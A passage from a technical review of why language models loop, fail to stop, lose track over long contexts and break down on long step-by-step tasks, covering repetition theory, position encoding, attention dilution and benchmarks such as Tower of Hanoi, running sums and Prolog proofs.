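In *A Theoretical Analysis of the Repetition Problem in Text Generation*, Fu, Lam and colleagues (2020) traced repetition to language itself. They simplified a language model to a Markov chain, in which the next word depends only on the current one. Under greedy decoding, each word then has exactly one successor. Unless it reaches the end token first, a text with a vocabulary of n words must reuse a word within n + 1 steps and then repeat the same cycle forever.

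For other decoding rules, they defined an average repetition probability:

R = Σₖ tr(B²ᵏ) / (ζn)ᵏ, summed over k = 1, 2, 3, …

Here B is the table of probabilities that one word follows another, excluding the end token, and ζn is the average number of words that can follow a given word. The diagonal of Bᵏ gives each word's chance of appearing again k steps later, and tr is the sum of a table's diagonal. The 2k steps represent going round a loop of k words twice, and the division adjusts for the number of possible routes.

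Fu and colleagues' bounds on R fall when probabilities are spread more evenly, which helps explain why a higher temperature reduces looping. The bounds rise when many words lead to the same next word, which they call a high-inflow word, because the text can then easily return to it. Fu and colleagues merged each high-inflow word with the word before it into a single unit, which reduced repetition in translation and ordinary text generation.

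Real models use much more than the previous word. To extend their theory to these models, Fu and colleagues assumed that the rest of the context changes the probabilities only slightly and in random directions. Self-reinforcement breaks this assumption because each repetition pushes the probabilities in the same direction. Xu and colleagues made a similar objection to the Markov simplification.

The role of high-inflow words is also doubtful. Vera Zúñiga (2026), in *What a Cross-Model Fixed-Point Census Can and Cannot Arbitrate About Repetition*, repeatedly chose the most likely next token from each of 17 models, showing the model only the last two tokens. In 12 of the 13 models that allowed a comparison, the most common endpoint was a high-inflow token. But these tokens were also very frequent, and only one model's endpoint had unusually high inflow compared with 50 other tokens of similar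 frequency.

In *Repetition In Repetition Out*, Li, Lan and colleagues (2023) attribute repetition to the training data. They sorted the texts in five datasets by how often pairs of words recurred, divided each dataset into six parts, and trained a GPT-2 model on each part. Models trained on more repetitive text wrote more repetitive text, amplifying the repetition in their training data more than tenfold.

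In a second experiment, they trained models on a full dataset but randomly hid repeated phrases from the attention mechanism. On Wikipedia text, this cut the share of repeated word pairs in the output from 47% to 10%, compared with 3.6% in human text. Hiding the same number of random words lowered the share only to 38%. Hiding repeated phrases also made the model worse at predicting real text, raising perplexity from 22 to 28. Prediction may have suffered because copying words tied to a text's subject is useful, which is also why training rewards it. When the researchers hid earlier mentions of these words, the model predicted the later mentions less well.

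The data account and the copying account are compatible. In *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining*, Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider (2025) found that how often and how reliably word pairs repeat in the training text strongly affects whether induction heads form. Hiding repeated phrases during training may therefore work by giving the model less practice at copying.

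But training data can't be the whole cause. Vera Zúñiga compared models of similar size trained on the same collection of text. Two Pythia models ended up repeating one token forever from over 40% of random starts, while the other families rarely did. This was a comparison of finished models rather than a training experiment, and it provides little evidence about long traces because as few as nine tokens of extra context can change the result.

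### Why a model may never stop

Welleck, Kulikov and colleagues (2020) showed in *Consistency of a Recurrent Language Model With Respect to Incomplete Decoding* that a model that is certain to stop eventually under unrestricted sampling may never stop under common decoding rules.

If the end token has a probability of at least some fixed ξ > 0 at every step, the chance of generating more than t tokens is at most (1 − ξ)ᵗ. This goes to zero as t grows, so the model eventually stops with probability 1. But greedy decoding, beam search, nucleus sampling and sampling from the k most likely tokens all exclude some tokens at each step, and the text never ends if the end token is always excluded.

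Suppose that at every step a model gives "check" a probability of 0.60, "wait" 0.39 and the end token 0.01. Unrestricted sampling stops after 100 tokens on average, and the chance of getting past 1,000 is about 0.004%. Greedy decoding writes "check" forever. Nucleus sampling with p = 0.95 also never stops, because "check" and "wait" add up to 0.99 and the end token is dropped. Sampling at a temperature of 0.5 can still produce the end token, but its probability falls to about 0.02%, so the average length rises to roughly 5,100 tokens.

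Welleck and colleagues proved that models exist that are certain never to stop generating text, but the proof doesn't show how often this happens in practice. They also tested a small GPT-2 model fine-tuned on Wikipedia text. With greedy decoding, it failed to finish within 500 tokens in 37.91% of cases.

One remedy is to keep the end token among the allowed choices at every step. Another is a self-terminating model, in which the probability of the end token can only rise. At the t-th token it is at least

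1 − (1 − ε)ᵗ

for a small constant ε that the designer chooses. Once this passes one half, even greedy decoding must stop. With ε = 0.0025, the value used for GPT-2, that happens by token 278 at the latest. The share of unfinished texts fell to zero, but perplexity rose from 20.92 to 27.25. Some of the texts still repeated themselves before they ended.

The theory applies directly to reasoning models, with the end-of-thinking token in place of the end token. Self-reinforcement can create the condition the theory requires, because once every token in a loop has a probability above 0.95, nucleus sampling with p = 0.95 keeps only the next token in the loop and excludes all others, including the end-of-thinking token. Pipis and colleagues found that Phi-4 reasoning models often reached an answer and then endlessly repeated lines such as "We'll produce answer in plain text."

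A self-terminating design works poorly for long traces. To allow 100,000 tokens of reasoning, ε would have to be about 0.000007, and a model stuck in a loop at token 5,000 could then keep looping for most of the remaining 95,000.

### Training models not to repeat

Most of the same researchers had earlier blamed the way models learn. Standard training raises the probability of the correct next token but doesn't specifically penalize repetition. Welleck, Kulikov and colleagues (2019), in *Neural Text Degeneration with Unlikelihood Training*, added a penalty:

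loss = −log p(correct token) − α × Σ log(1 − p(c))

The sum runs over the tokens c that have already appeared in the text, except the correct one, and α sets the strength of the penalty. With α = 1, giving such a token a probability of 0.9 adds 2.3 to the loss, while a probability of 0.1 adds 0.1. In a second version, the model writes its own continuation and the penalty applies to tokens in repeated phrases. This version also addresses exposure bias.

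Before this training, 43% of the phrases in greedy continuations were repeats, compared with 0.5% in human text. Fewer than 1,500 updates with the second version substantially reduced repetition, with little effect on perplexity. Human judges preferred text that the new models generated with beam search to text that standard models generated with nucleus sampling.

Later tests weakened the claim that the training objective was the main cause. Li and colleagues found that the first version reduced repeated word pairs only from 47% to 37%, about as much as hiding random words did. Their own method reduced repetition far more while keeping the standard objective.

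Xu and colleagues objected that unlikelihood training also penalizes necessary repetition, such as names. The problem would be worse in a reasoning trace, which has to reuse variables and results. Their alternative, DITTO, trains the model on sentences repeated many times and teaches it to give each copy a lower probability than the last. They reported much less repetition without worsening perplexity. When Li and colleagues tested DITTO, repeated word pairs fell only from 47% to 44%, but that measure counts every recurring pair, whereas DITTO targets whole sentences. It isn't clear that either method would stop a model from rechecking the same step in new words.

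### Why looping faded and came back

By 2023 looping was rare in chatbots such as ChatGPT. Li and colleagues found that repetition fell sharply as Meta's OPT models grew to 6.7 billion parameters, but was still high at 66 billion. Instruction tuning, which trains a model on requests paired with good responses, seemed to help more. When Li's group tuned Llama 2 on Alpaca, a dataset with little repetition, the share of repeated word pairs in its output fell from 48% to 15%. Tuning it on instructions built from Wikipedia text, which repeats more, raised the share to 54%. The low repetition in the training responses therefore mattered more than the instruction format.

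Looping returned with reasoning models. Pipis and colleagues found that some instruction-tuned models, including Phi-4, barely looped, while reasoning models from the same families looped heavily. They suggest that the cause is the training traces, which are full of restating, backtracking and rechecking. A model that has learned these moves well but has poorly learned the step that would advance the solution may keep repeating them. This extends the training-data explanation from repeated words to repeated actions, which a count of word pairs would largely miss.

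The comparison doesn't prove this explanation, since reasoning models write much longer responses and so have more chances to fall into a loop. If it is right, cleaning the training data will be harder than it was for instruction tuning, because the rechecking that leads to loops is also how a model catches its mistakes.

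## Theories of why long traces strain attention and position encoding

Rechecking a step helps only if the model can find the step in its own text and read it correctly. Two theories about the transformer, the design behind most current language models, predict that this gets harder as a trace grows. One is about how the model represents the distance between tokens, and the other is about how it divides its attention among them.

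### How a model represents position

The model computes attention weights from scores, and it gets each score by comparing a vector for the current token (the query) with a vector for an earlier token (its key). "Dog bites man" and "man bites dog" contain the same words but mean different things, so the scores also have to reflect each token's position.

Most open models use rotary position encoding, or RoPE. It splits each query and key into pairs of numbers, treats each pair as the hand of a clock, and turns the hand by an angle proportional to the token's position. Pair i turns by θᵢ = b^(−2i/d) radians per token, where d is the length of the vector and b is a constant, typically between 10,000 and 1 million. The score for a query at position t and a key at position s is then

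score = Σᵢ aᵢ cos((t − s)θᵢ + φᵢ)

where aᵢ and φᵢ depend on the content of the two tokens. Position enters only through the distance t − s.

The hands turn at very different speeds. *RoPE at the End of Its Rope?* (Wu, Du and Peng, 2026) gives an example with 64 pairs, Llama 3's base and a text of 32,768 tokens. The fastest hand makes more than 5,000 full turns and the slowest makes about a hundredth of one. By the same formula, 22 of the 64 hands don't complete a turn within that text.

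*YaRN* (Peng, Quesnelle and colleagues, 2023) explains why these slow hands cause trouble when a text is longer than those in training. During training, a fast hand passes through every angle many times, so a longer text adds no new ones. A slow hand covers only part of the circle, and greater distances turn it to angles that the model has had no chance to learn to interpret.

ALiBi, another method, subtracts a penalty from each attention score in proportion to distance, at a different rate in each head. This avoids unfamiliar angles but gives distant tokens less weight. Even at the lowest rate in the standard design, 1/256 per token, a constraint 10,000 tokens back has its score reduced by about 39, which divides its weight by about 10¹⁷. Peng and colleagues say that ALiBi works on texts somewhat longer than those in training, but not much longer. According to *Jet-Long* (2026), RoPE has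 largely replaced it.

### What extension methods change

The simplest way to extend a RoPE model's context window is to slow all of its position-encoding rotations by the same factor. To go from 4,000 to 32,000 tokens, each rotation turns an eighth as far per token, which keeps every angle within the trained range but makes neighboring tokens harder to tell apart. Peng and colleagues report that output starts to degrade at about this factor of eight, even after further training.

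YaRN slows only some of the rotations that encode position. For Llama models, it leaves a rotation unchanged if it completes more than 32 turns within the original context window, slows it by the full extension factor, s, if it completes less than one, and blends the two speeds in between. It also multiplies every attention score by (0.1 ln s + 1)², which makes attention more selective. Peng and colleagues used YaRN to extend Llama 2's context window from about 4,000 tokens to 128,000, with further training on 64,000-token segments.

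A more recent version trains on short texts but gives their tokens position numbers from a much larger range, which exposes the model to long distances with less computation than training on long texts. *Randomized YaRN Improves Length Generalization for Long-Context Reasoning* (Mehta, Yin and Durrett, 2026) found that this beat standard fine-tuning at 16,000 to 128,000 tokens, with the largest gains at lengths far beyond the training data.

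A model whose context window has been extended can write fluently without using distant text. *Base of RoPE Bounds Context Length* (2024) showed that with an unsuitable RoPE base, a model can keep its perplexity low while losing the ability to retrieve distant information.

Stretching may also have limits. Fast hands let a model distinguish neighboring tokens, but over long distances their combined effect fluctuates like noise. In an example from Wu and colleagues, a query about a country scores "France" above "chair" at one distance and below it at another, although the words haven't changed. Slow hands avoid such reversals but barely distinguish neighbors. The researchers prove that, under certain conditions, a single comparison in one attention head must have at least one of these problems beyond some length. Existing models seem to have room for improvement before they reach that limit,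 since adjusting the strength of the fast hands, without any training, raised Qwen3-8B's accuracy by 20 percentage points in the best case.

### The window, the training texts and the training traces

A model's advertised context window may be far longer than the text it has learned to use. The extended version of Llama 2 has a window of 128,000 tokens, but nearly all its training used texts of about 4,000 tokens. For reasoning models, the length of the traces used in reinforcement learning also matters.

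Even within the training length, training examples contain far fewer pairs of tokens that are far apart than pairs that are close together. A text of 4,000 tokens contains 3,999 pairs at distance 1 but only one pair at distance 3,999. Only about a ninth of all pairs are more than two-thirds of the text apart. *Why Does the Effective Context Length of LLMs Fall Short?* (2024) compared models trained on texts of 2,000 and 4,000 tokens. Both could reliably use a context of 1,280 tokens once that distance had occurred about 100 billion times in training, so frequency mattered more than the maximum length. Newer models may have been trained on far more long text. *Position Encoding in Transformers* (2026) adds that effective length also depends on the fine-tuning data, the attention heads and the task.

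Reinforcement learning introduces a similar limit. In *Reasoning Cache*, Wu, Qu and colleagues (2026) report that earlier methods let models reason productively for up to three or four times their training length, after which accuracy levelled off and traces became repetitive. In their method, the model reasons for a while, writes a short summary, discards the trace and continues from the summary. They trained a small model this way with a limit of 16,000 tokens. As its total reasoning grew from 16,000 to 512,000 tokens, its accuracy on HMMT, a high-school mathematics contest, rose from 40% to nearly 70%. A model can therefore reason at great length without attending to a very long text at any point.

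### How attention thins out

Suppose that one relevant token has a score g points higher than every other token. Among N tokens, its share of the attention is

w = eᵍ / (eᵍ + N − 1)

With a lead of 10, the relevant token gets about 96% of the weight among 1,000 tokens and about 18% among 100,000. To keep 96% among 100,000, it would need a lead of about 14.6. Every tenfold increase in length requires another 2.3 points, so the lead has to grow with the logarithm of the number of tokens, as *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) also shows.

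This calculation assumes a single attention head, one relevant token, equal scores for all other tokens, and a lead that doesn't change with length. A real model has many heads in many layers, and a share of 18% may be enough for it to use the information. But irrelevant tokens also vary in score, and the more of them there are, the more likely one is to score highly by chance.

In a reasoning trace, the model writes most of the added text. *LaPA²* (2025) calculates that if all tokens received equal attention, a fixed instruction's share of attention would equal its share of the text. A 200-token problem statement would get 1% of the attention once the whole text reached 20,000 tokens.

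One remedy is to multiply the scores by a factor that grows with log N. In the example above, this would raise the lead from 10 at 1,000 tokens to 16.7 at 100,000, and the relevant token would get 99% of the weight. Chen, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Critical attention scaling in long-context transformers*, proved that this is the right rate in a simplified model where all tokens are about equally similar. If the factor is too small, attention spreads almost evenly over the text, and if it is too large, each token attends only to itself. They note that assuming random scores gives a factor that grows with the square root of log N instead.

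Other remedies keep irrelevant tokens from taking attention away from relevant ones. *Long-Context Generalization with Sparse Attention* (2025) replaces the usual attention formula with one that can give a token a weight of exactly zero, so adding irrelevant text need not change the other weights. *Can Language Models Actually Retrieve In-Context?* (2026) considers scoring whole documents first and keeping only a shortlist.

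### Filler and rivals

Some tokens receive far more attention than others. In the worked example, a competing token with the same score as the relevant token receives as much attention weight as 22,000 irrelevant tokens combined.

Liu (2026), in *Length Is Cheap, Competition Is Not*, tested how well five small open models could recall a statement such as "The secret code of the river is 4821" from a longer text. With neutral filler, one model's accuracy stayed at 96% or higher up to 32,000 tokens. When the filler consisted of similar statements, some giving other codes for the river, its accuracy fell to between 11% and 21%. In shorter texts, the five models scored at least 97% if no statement contradicted the right one, and between 25% and 52% if at least one did. The share of attention on the right statement predicted errors much better than length did, though this is a correlation.

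If this carries over to reasoning, abandoned attempts may do more harm than length does. The three conflicting values in R1's seating trace would be competing items of this kind.

Du, Tian and colleagues (2025), in *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval*, found instead that longer input can lower accuracy even when a model retrieves the information it needs. They inserted up to 30,000 tokens of essays between the information in a problem and the question. Llama-3.1-8B could still recite 970 of 1,000 multiple-choice problems exactly, but its accuracy fell by 24%. Inserting blank space also lowered accuracy, though less in stronger models. GPT-4o lost 7 points on grade-school mathematics and none on adding three numbers.

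They then hid the padding from attention but left the position numbers unchanged, so the model could attend only to the problem, with a large gap in the position numbers in the middle. Accuracy at 30,000 tokens still fell by at least 7.9 points on every task. They took this as evidence that length alone hurts performance.

Liu disputes this. In the recall task, hiding the filler cut accuracy to about 50% at 32,000 tokens, while leaving it visible barely reduced accuracy. Such gaps never occur in training, so the test may measure the effect of the gap rather than of length. Liu's results don't rule out a length effect in reasoning, though. On multiple-choice questions, 4,096 tokens of blank space lowered one small model's accuracy from 59% to 36%, while neutral text lowered it only to 57.5%.

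### The Deterministic Horizon

*The Deterministic Horizon* (Guo, Wu and Yiu, 2026) applies the weakening-attention idea to step-by-step reasoning. In its main task, a model has to turn one list into another, such as 3, 1, 4, 2, 5 into 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, by swapping neighboring items and writing out the list after each swap. A problem's depth is the smallest number of swaps that solves it.

They assume that the hazard, the chance of a first error at step i, rises in a straight line:

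εᵢ = ε₀ + c × i

Here ε₀ is the basic error rate and c is the increase per step. For GPT-4o they estimate ε₀ = 0.02 and c = 0.001, so the error rate is about 2% at the start and 4% at step 20. Multiplying the chances of getting each step right, and using the fact that 1 − x is never more than e⁻ˣ, gives their theorem:

P(no error in m steps) ≤ exp(−ε₀m − cm(m + 1)/2)

For GPT-4o the bound falls to 50% at about 22 steps. With a constant error rate of 2%, it would take about 35.

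Across twelve models, accuracy fell to 50% at depths between 19 and 31. The models solved 17% to 42% of problems deeper than 20 on their own, and 76% to 94% when they could call a program that finds the answer. Fine-tuning Llama-3.1-8B on 5,000 ideal solutions raised accuracy on these problems by only 0.9 points. Guo and colleagues see this as a sign of an architectural limit, but acknowledge that they fine-tuned only one model on one fairly small dataset.

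They also found that the critical depth was close to 0.314 times the square root of the model's width, the length of its internal vector for each token. This gives 20 steps for a width of 4,096 and 28 for 8,192. The fit uses four models with only three different widths, and the researchers say that a formula based on the number of parameters fits at least as well. The critical depths are also hard to reconcile with the accuracy figures. Llama-3.3-70B has a higher critical depth than GPT-4o (28 versus 22), yet it solved fewer of the problems deeper than 20. Both can be true only if Llama's accuracy drops very steeply after depth 28.

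The theorem limits the chance that a trace has no errors, while the experiments measure whether the final answer is right, which it can be even if the model makes a mistake and recovers. Guo and colleagues say they don't claim the bound applies directly to task accuracy. They estimated ε₀ and c from the accuracy curve rather than from errors at individual steps, so the close match between the formula and that curve isn't an independent test.

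The link to attention is also weak. By the paper's estimate, a single attention layer could carry about 18,000 bits, while a list of 16 items needs only 44, so total capacity isn't the limit. Attention spread out as traces grew, but this accounts for only about 11% of the assumed rise in the error rate. The rest would have to come from a loss of attention to key tokens, which was not measured separately.

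Cutting Llama-3.3-70B's context window from 128,000 tokens to 8,000 lowered the critical depth only from 28 to 27. Guo and colleagues conclude that the size of the window isn't what limits the model. But the model's traces averaged only about 1,400 tokens, so the smaller window would rarely have removed anything.

Such short traces also make thinning an unlikely cause. In the worked example, going from 700 to 1,400 tokens lowers the relevant token's share only from 97% to 94%. Rivals seem a better explanation, because every step adds another list of the same numbers.

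### Telling tokens and steps apart

If attention spreads too thinly or the distances between tokens become unfamiliar to the model, accuracy should fall as tokens accumulate, even when every earlier token is correct. If the problem is that earlier steps compete for attention, accuracy should fall with the number of steps, even if each step is short. Sinha and colleagues' tests with error-free histories can't distinguish these explanations because turns and tokens increased together, as they do in most agent tasks.

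An experiment would have to change one while holding the other fixed. The table lists each explanation's predicted effect on the accuracy of the next step, starting from a correct history.

| Change to the history | Thinning attention | Unfamiliar distances | Rivals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add neutral text between the steps | Falls | Falls | No change |
| Skip position numbers without adding text | No change | Falls | No change |
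| Replace neutral text with more steps, at the same length | Little change | No change | Falls |
| Delete old steps and keep the current state | Rises | Rises | Rises |

Researchers have tried versions of all four, with mixed results. Adding neutral text did almost no harm in Liu's recall task, but adding essays hurt performance in Du and colleagues' reasoning tasks. Skipping position numbers lowered accuracy in both studies. This supports the idea that unfamiliar distances matter, though real traces have no such gaps. Liu's rival statements had by far the largest effect, but they contradicted the right answer, while the earlier steps of a correct trace are only out of date. The gains from *Reasoning Cache* fit all three explanations, and a summary may also help by removing mistakes.

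Liu and Du's group also supplied the text themselves, mostly to small models that don't write long reasoning traces. A more direct test would be to take a correct trace from a current reasoning model, insert neutral text between its steps, and measure how accurately the model carries out the next step. A second version would keep the total length fixed and vary the number of steps.

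## Controlled tasks that require following a known procedure for many steps

A model may fail on a hard mathematics problem because it does not know how to solve it. Tasks with a known procedure and easy steps avoid this difficulty, because researchers can lengthen them without making any single step harder.

### The Tower of Hanoi dispute

In June 2025, Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple started a long argument with *The Illusion of Thinking*, in which they gave reasoning models four puzzles whose size they could vary. In the Tower of Hanoi, the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, never placing a larger disk on a smaller one. A short rule solves it for any number of disks, but the shortest solution for n disks takes 2ⁿ − 1 moves, so 7 disks need 127 moves and 8 need 255. In Checker Jumping, red and blue checkers on a line swap sides. In River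 Crossing, actors and their agents share a small boat, and no actor may be with someone else's agent unless the actor's own agent is there too. In Blocks World, the player rearranges stacks of blocks.

The researchers took 25 samples from each model at each puzzle size and allowed Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1 up to 64,000 tokens. On small puzzles, the ordinary versions of these models matched or outperformed the reasoning versions. The reasoning versions did better on medium-sized puzzles. Beyond a certain size, which differed between models and puzzles, accuracy fell to nearly zero for all of them.

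Traces grew with the size of the puzzle until accuracy was about to collapse, and then they got shorter, although most were well below the token limit. The drop was steepest in OpenAI's o3-mini and milder in Claude. Shojaee and colleagues also checked the intermediate solutions in Claude's traces. With eight or more disks, almost none were right, whether early or late in the trace.

*Comment on The Illusion of Thinking* (2025) argues that token limits could explain the collapse. If a model must list all the moves so far at each step, at about ten tokens per move, a puzzle with M moves takes roughly 5M² tokens. Seven disks would then need about 81,000 tokens, which is over the limit. But if the model writes the list only once, twelve disks need only about 41,000 tokens.

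The second calculation seems closer to what models did. *Limits of Emergent Reasoning of Large Language Models in Agentic Frameworks* (2025) reran the Tower of Hanoi with a limit of 30,000 tokens, and no model reached that limit. This rules out the simplest version of the objection, that the software cut the answers off. Models may still have shortened their answers because the full list would be very long, which would also fit the shrinking traces.

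Another objection, that some of the River Crossing puzzles had no solution, was correct. *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025) points out that River Crossing with N pairs and a boat for k people has a solution only if k is at least 4 or N is at most 2k − 1. The Apple team used a boat for three on its larger puzzles, so every puzzle with six or more pairs was impossible. In a later version of *The Illusion of Thinking* (2025), the team restricted its analysis to fewer than six pairs. The Tower of Hanoi always has a solution, so the error does not affect that result.

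Researchers disagree more deeply about what the failures mean. Sinha and colleagues think the models knew how to solve the puzzles, since they followed the right plan for many moves, but failed to carry it out. *BeyondBench* (2025) gives an example from Qwen3-4B, a small model running without a reasoning trace. On the seven-disk puzzle, it made 22 correct moves. At move 23 it tried to put disk 5 on top of the smaller disk 3, although the shortest solution moves the smallest disk on every odd-numbered move. It then wrote 40 more moves, many of them illegal, and announced at move 63 that the puzzle was solved.

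Apple's team found that models did no better when the prompt included the solution procedure. Critics replied that models already know the procedure for the Tower of Hanoi, so supplying it adds nothing. The team then supplied the procedure for Checker Jumping, a less familiar puzzle, and again saw no improvement. They concluded that reasoning models have a basic weakness in executing logical steps.

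The two sides largely agree that execution fails. They disagree about whether reliable execution is part of reasoning, which is mostly a dispute over the definition of "reasoning". The Checker Jumping result is harder to explain as a simple accumulation of slips. Models collapsed earlier on it than on the Tower of Hanoi, although it takes fewer moves, so the number of moves can't be the only factor.

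### Execution with the plan supplied

Sinha and colleagues designed their running-sum task so that the model doesn't have to plan or supply any knowledge itself. The prompt provides all the necessary knowledge in a dictionary that gives each of 100 common five-letter words a whole number between −99 and 99. The user provides the plan by naming a word in each turn. The model then looks up the word's number, adds it to the running total and reports the new total.

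In the main experiment, models from the Qwen3 and Gemma3 families answered without writing any reasoning. All but the two smallest were nearly perfect on the first turn. But Qwen3-32B, the best model, made at least one mistake within 15 turns in more than half of its runs. By the horizon formula, that corresponds to an accuracy of about 95.5% per turn. Larger models stayed accurate for many more turns than smaller ones, even though the small models had all the knowledge the task requires.

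The researchers then tested parts of the task separately. Models were almost perfect at looking up numbers without adding them, and at adding pairs of numbers without keeping a total. Their accuracy declined slowly when they were given the numbers and had to keep a running total, and declined faster when they also had to look the numbers up. The difficulty is therefore in keeping a changing value correct while doing something else.

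Accuracy also fell as the task went on, partly through self-conditioning, in which mistakes already in the record make new ones more likely. Even models with more than 200 billion parameters, such as DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2, were susceptible. The researchers suggest that self-conditioning has the same source as a model's ability to pick up a task from examples in its prompt. Wrong totals in the record would then act as examples for the model to follow.

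Prompting models to recheck the previous total at every turn didn't solve the problem. Gemma3 models improved at first but then ran out of context sooner. Qwen3's reasoning models barely improved and sometimes made arithmetic mistakes while rechecking.

Gemma3-12B stayed accurate for longer when a sliding window limited its view to the most recent turns, and smaller windows helped more. The model can work this way because the last total contains everything it needs from earlier turns, which is seldom true of a proof or a program. Sinha and colleagues see the result as evidence that hiding old mistakes keeps them from leading to new ones. But a window also removes old correct totals, which could compete for attention, so the experiment doesn't show which removal helped.

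Qwen3's reasoning models resisted self-conditioning, but prompting ordinary models to think step by step did not prevent it. Reinforcement learning could explain the difference, but the comparison is confounded because only the prompted models kept their earlier reasoning traces. Without those traces, they stopped reasoning.

### How much a model can do in one answer

Sinha and colleagues also gave models a list of words all at once and measured the longest list each model could add up correctly at least 80% of the time. Without a reasoning trace, no model managed more than about six words, not even very large ones such as DeepSeek-V3. DeepSeek-R1, the reasoning version of V3, handled more than 100. Voting among many short answers, with the same total number of tokens, improved results little by comparison.

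Among the best models of 2025, GPT-5 reached 2,176 steps, compared with 432 for Claude Sonnet 4, 384 for Grok 4 and 120 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. If every step has the same independent risk of error and no error is corrected, GPT-5's result implies about one error in 9,800 steps, and Claude's about one in 1,900. The researchers ran only 20 to 50 trials per model to save money. All four companies have since released newer models.

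They concede that this version of the task could become obsolete in another way. Addition works in any order, so a model could in principle learn to add a long list in a single pass, without writing out any steps. They repeated the test with products of 2 × 2 matrices, which are harder to compute in parallel. Models couldn't multiply even two matrices without a reasoning trace, but got much further with one.

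### Proofs that branch

More recent models also break down on a task that looks much shorter. *Probing for Long-Horizon Deductive Reasoning Capabilities in Language Models with Prolog* (Al-Negheimish, Ilieva and Kim, 2026) tests models on small programs in Prolog, a language made of facts and rules. For example, a rule might let an employee use a system if the employee has approval for it and has completed security training, and approval might in turn depend on a background check. The model has to say whether a final statement follows from the program. Half of the statements do, so guessing gives 50% accuracy.

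Depth is the length of the longest chain of rules between the statement and a fact. The benchmark, ProloNg, goes up to depth 22. All eight models were nearly perfect at shallow depths, and most were close to guessing beyond depth 10. Claude Opus 4.7 stayed accurate until about depth 12, fell sharply between 14 and 16, and was near chance at 22. GPT-5.5 stayed accurate up to depth 16 and still scored 67% at depth 20. Alnegheimish, Ilieva and Kim had stated in an earlier abstract, *Reasoning Models Lose their Way with Long Deduction*, that every model fell to chance as depth grew, which is too strong given GPT-5.5's score at depth 20.

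A proof of depth 22 takes far more than 22 steps, because most rules have two or more conditions and each condition can have a rule of its own. A typical program has about 360 rules and facts at depth 10, nearly 6,700 at depth 20, and about 8,800 at depth 22. The proof needs all of them, and the program lists them in random order.

When models fail, they mostly answer that the statement can't be proved. Al-Negheimish and colleagues think the models are in effect giving up. DeepSeek-V4-Pro wrongly rejected 97 of the 100 provable statements at depth 22, each time claiming that a condition was missing when it was in the program. Even its correct rejections were mostly luck, since it identified the missing fact in only 11% of those traces. GPT-5.5 identified it in 34 of 84 correct rejections, judging by the summaries OpenAI provides instead of full traces.

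Ordinary slips would produce the same bias. To accept a statement, a model has to confirm every condition, so wrongly reporting even one fact as missing turns a yes into a no. If this happened once in 10,000 checks, the model would wrongly reject 4% of provable statements at depth 10 but 49% at depth 20. GPT-5.5's score of 67% at depth 20 is about what one such error in 6,000 to 10,000 checks would produce, depending on how well it did on the unprovable statements. That is close to the error rate implied by GPT-5's result on the running sum, even though the limit on that task is 2,176 steps and the limit here is a depth of about 20.

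This calculation assumes that the model works through the whole proof, but the traces are too short for that. GPT-5.5, Claude, DeepSeek and GPT-5.4-mini averaged fewer than 20,000 tokens at every depth, which at depth 20 is about three tokens per rule or fact. They must have skipped most of the written work, so giving up probably explains much of the failure at the greatest depths. The token limit was also tight, since most models could write only 64,000 tokens, or about seven per rule or fact at depth 22. Al-Negheimish and colleagues acknowledge that a larger budget might raise accuracy.

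Deeper problems also have longer programs, and length alone could cause errors. To separate the two effects, the researchers asked four open models questions of different depths about the same programs, each about 2,600 tokens long. Accuracy fell from 86% at depth 0, where the model only has to find one fact, to 68% at depth 10. In the original test, the programs for depth-0 questions were about 130 tokens long, and accuracy was 99%. The longer programs therefore lowered accuracy on the simplest questions by about 14 percentage points, and greater depth lowered it by another 17.

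### Corridors and long chains

*SokoBench* (Monti, Nicolini and colleagues, 2026) tests models on a task that requires almost no decisions. It uses a version of Sokoban, a puzzle game in which a character pushes boxes onto marked squares. This version has one box in a straight corridor, with the character at one end and the goal at the other, so the solution is to keep moving in the same direction the right number of times. The accuracy of DeepSeek-R1, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss-120B still fell steadily once a solution needed more than about 25 to 30 moves.

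The main cause was miscounting. The map shows the corridor as a row of identical characters, and an answer is correct only if it has exactly the right number of moves. On longer corridors, models also often repeated the same action or thought until they reached the 32,768-token limit.

The researchers then let GPT-5-mini describe the map in a formal planning language and pass the description to a program that finds the solution. This helped only modestly. Only seven of 320 attempts failed because of syntax errors. Far more often, the description was valid but had the wrong distances because the model had miscounted while writing it, so the program solved a different corridor.

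In the first version of the paper, Monti and colleagues concluded that models have a fundamental limit on planning ahead. In the abstract of the journal version, they instead attribute the failures to errors that the model can't undo, and they mention character-level counting. The second explanation fits the evidence better.

SokoBench also does not reproduce the shrinking traces. The models wrote more tokens as corridors got longer, and wrong answers took more tokens than correct ones. In ProloNg, the Qwen3.5 models also wrote more as problems got deeper, while Kimi K2.6's output peaked at about depth 16 and then fell. Shrinking traces on long problems therefore seem to be specific to certain models, rather than common to all reasoning models near their limits, and may result from how developers trained those models.

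*The Logic Chain Breaking Point* (Islam, Ameen and Hamid, 2026) reported that most small models can follow a chain of 128 logical steps. The prompt gives rules such as "if X₀ then X₁" and "if X₁ then X₂", with meaningless names in place of the X's, and states that X₀ is true. The model then says whether the last X in the chain is true, false or indeterminate. Of 16 open models that can run on a home computer, 14 got at least 95% right at 128 steps.

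This is weaker evidence than it looks, because the correct answer to every question is "true". Seven ordinary models scored 100% even though they could use at most 128 tokens to answer, too few to write out a chain of 128 steps. When Islam and colleagues added a premise that contradicted the chain and counted only "indeterminate" as correct, these seven scored very close to zero, usually because they still answered "true". The prompt included no instructions for handling contradictions, so this doesn't prove that the models missed the conflict. But showing that they follow the chain at all would require a benchmark that includes some false conclusions.

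The results for the nine reasoning models are more informative because these models had room to work through the steps. Seven of them scored at least 95%, while a small model distilled from R1 scored 70%. Each score is based on 20 trials or fewer and excludes answers that hit the token limit. Counting gpt-oss-20b's two missing answers as failures would lower its score from 100% to 90%.

### Updates that spread

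Two tasks from Chapra and colleagues show that how well models follow a long procedure depends on the kind of step. In one, the model tracks seven variables, each holding a digit, through many simple changes. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, without special training for long reasoning in this setting, got 55% right after 50 changes. In the other, ten agents form alliances and rivalries, and each new link can imply others, because the allies of an ally may become allies too. Models failed in 1,953 of 2,000 trials, and only Claude had any success beyond the shortest ones.

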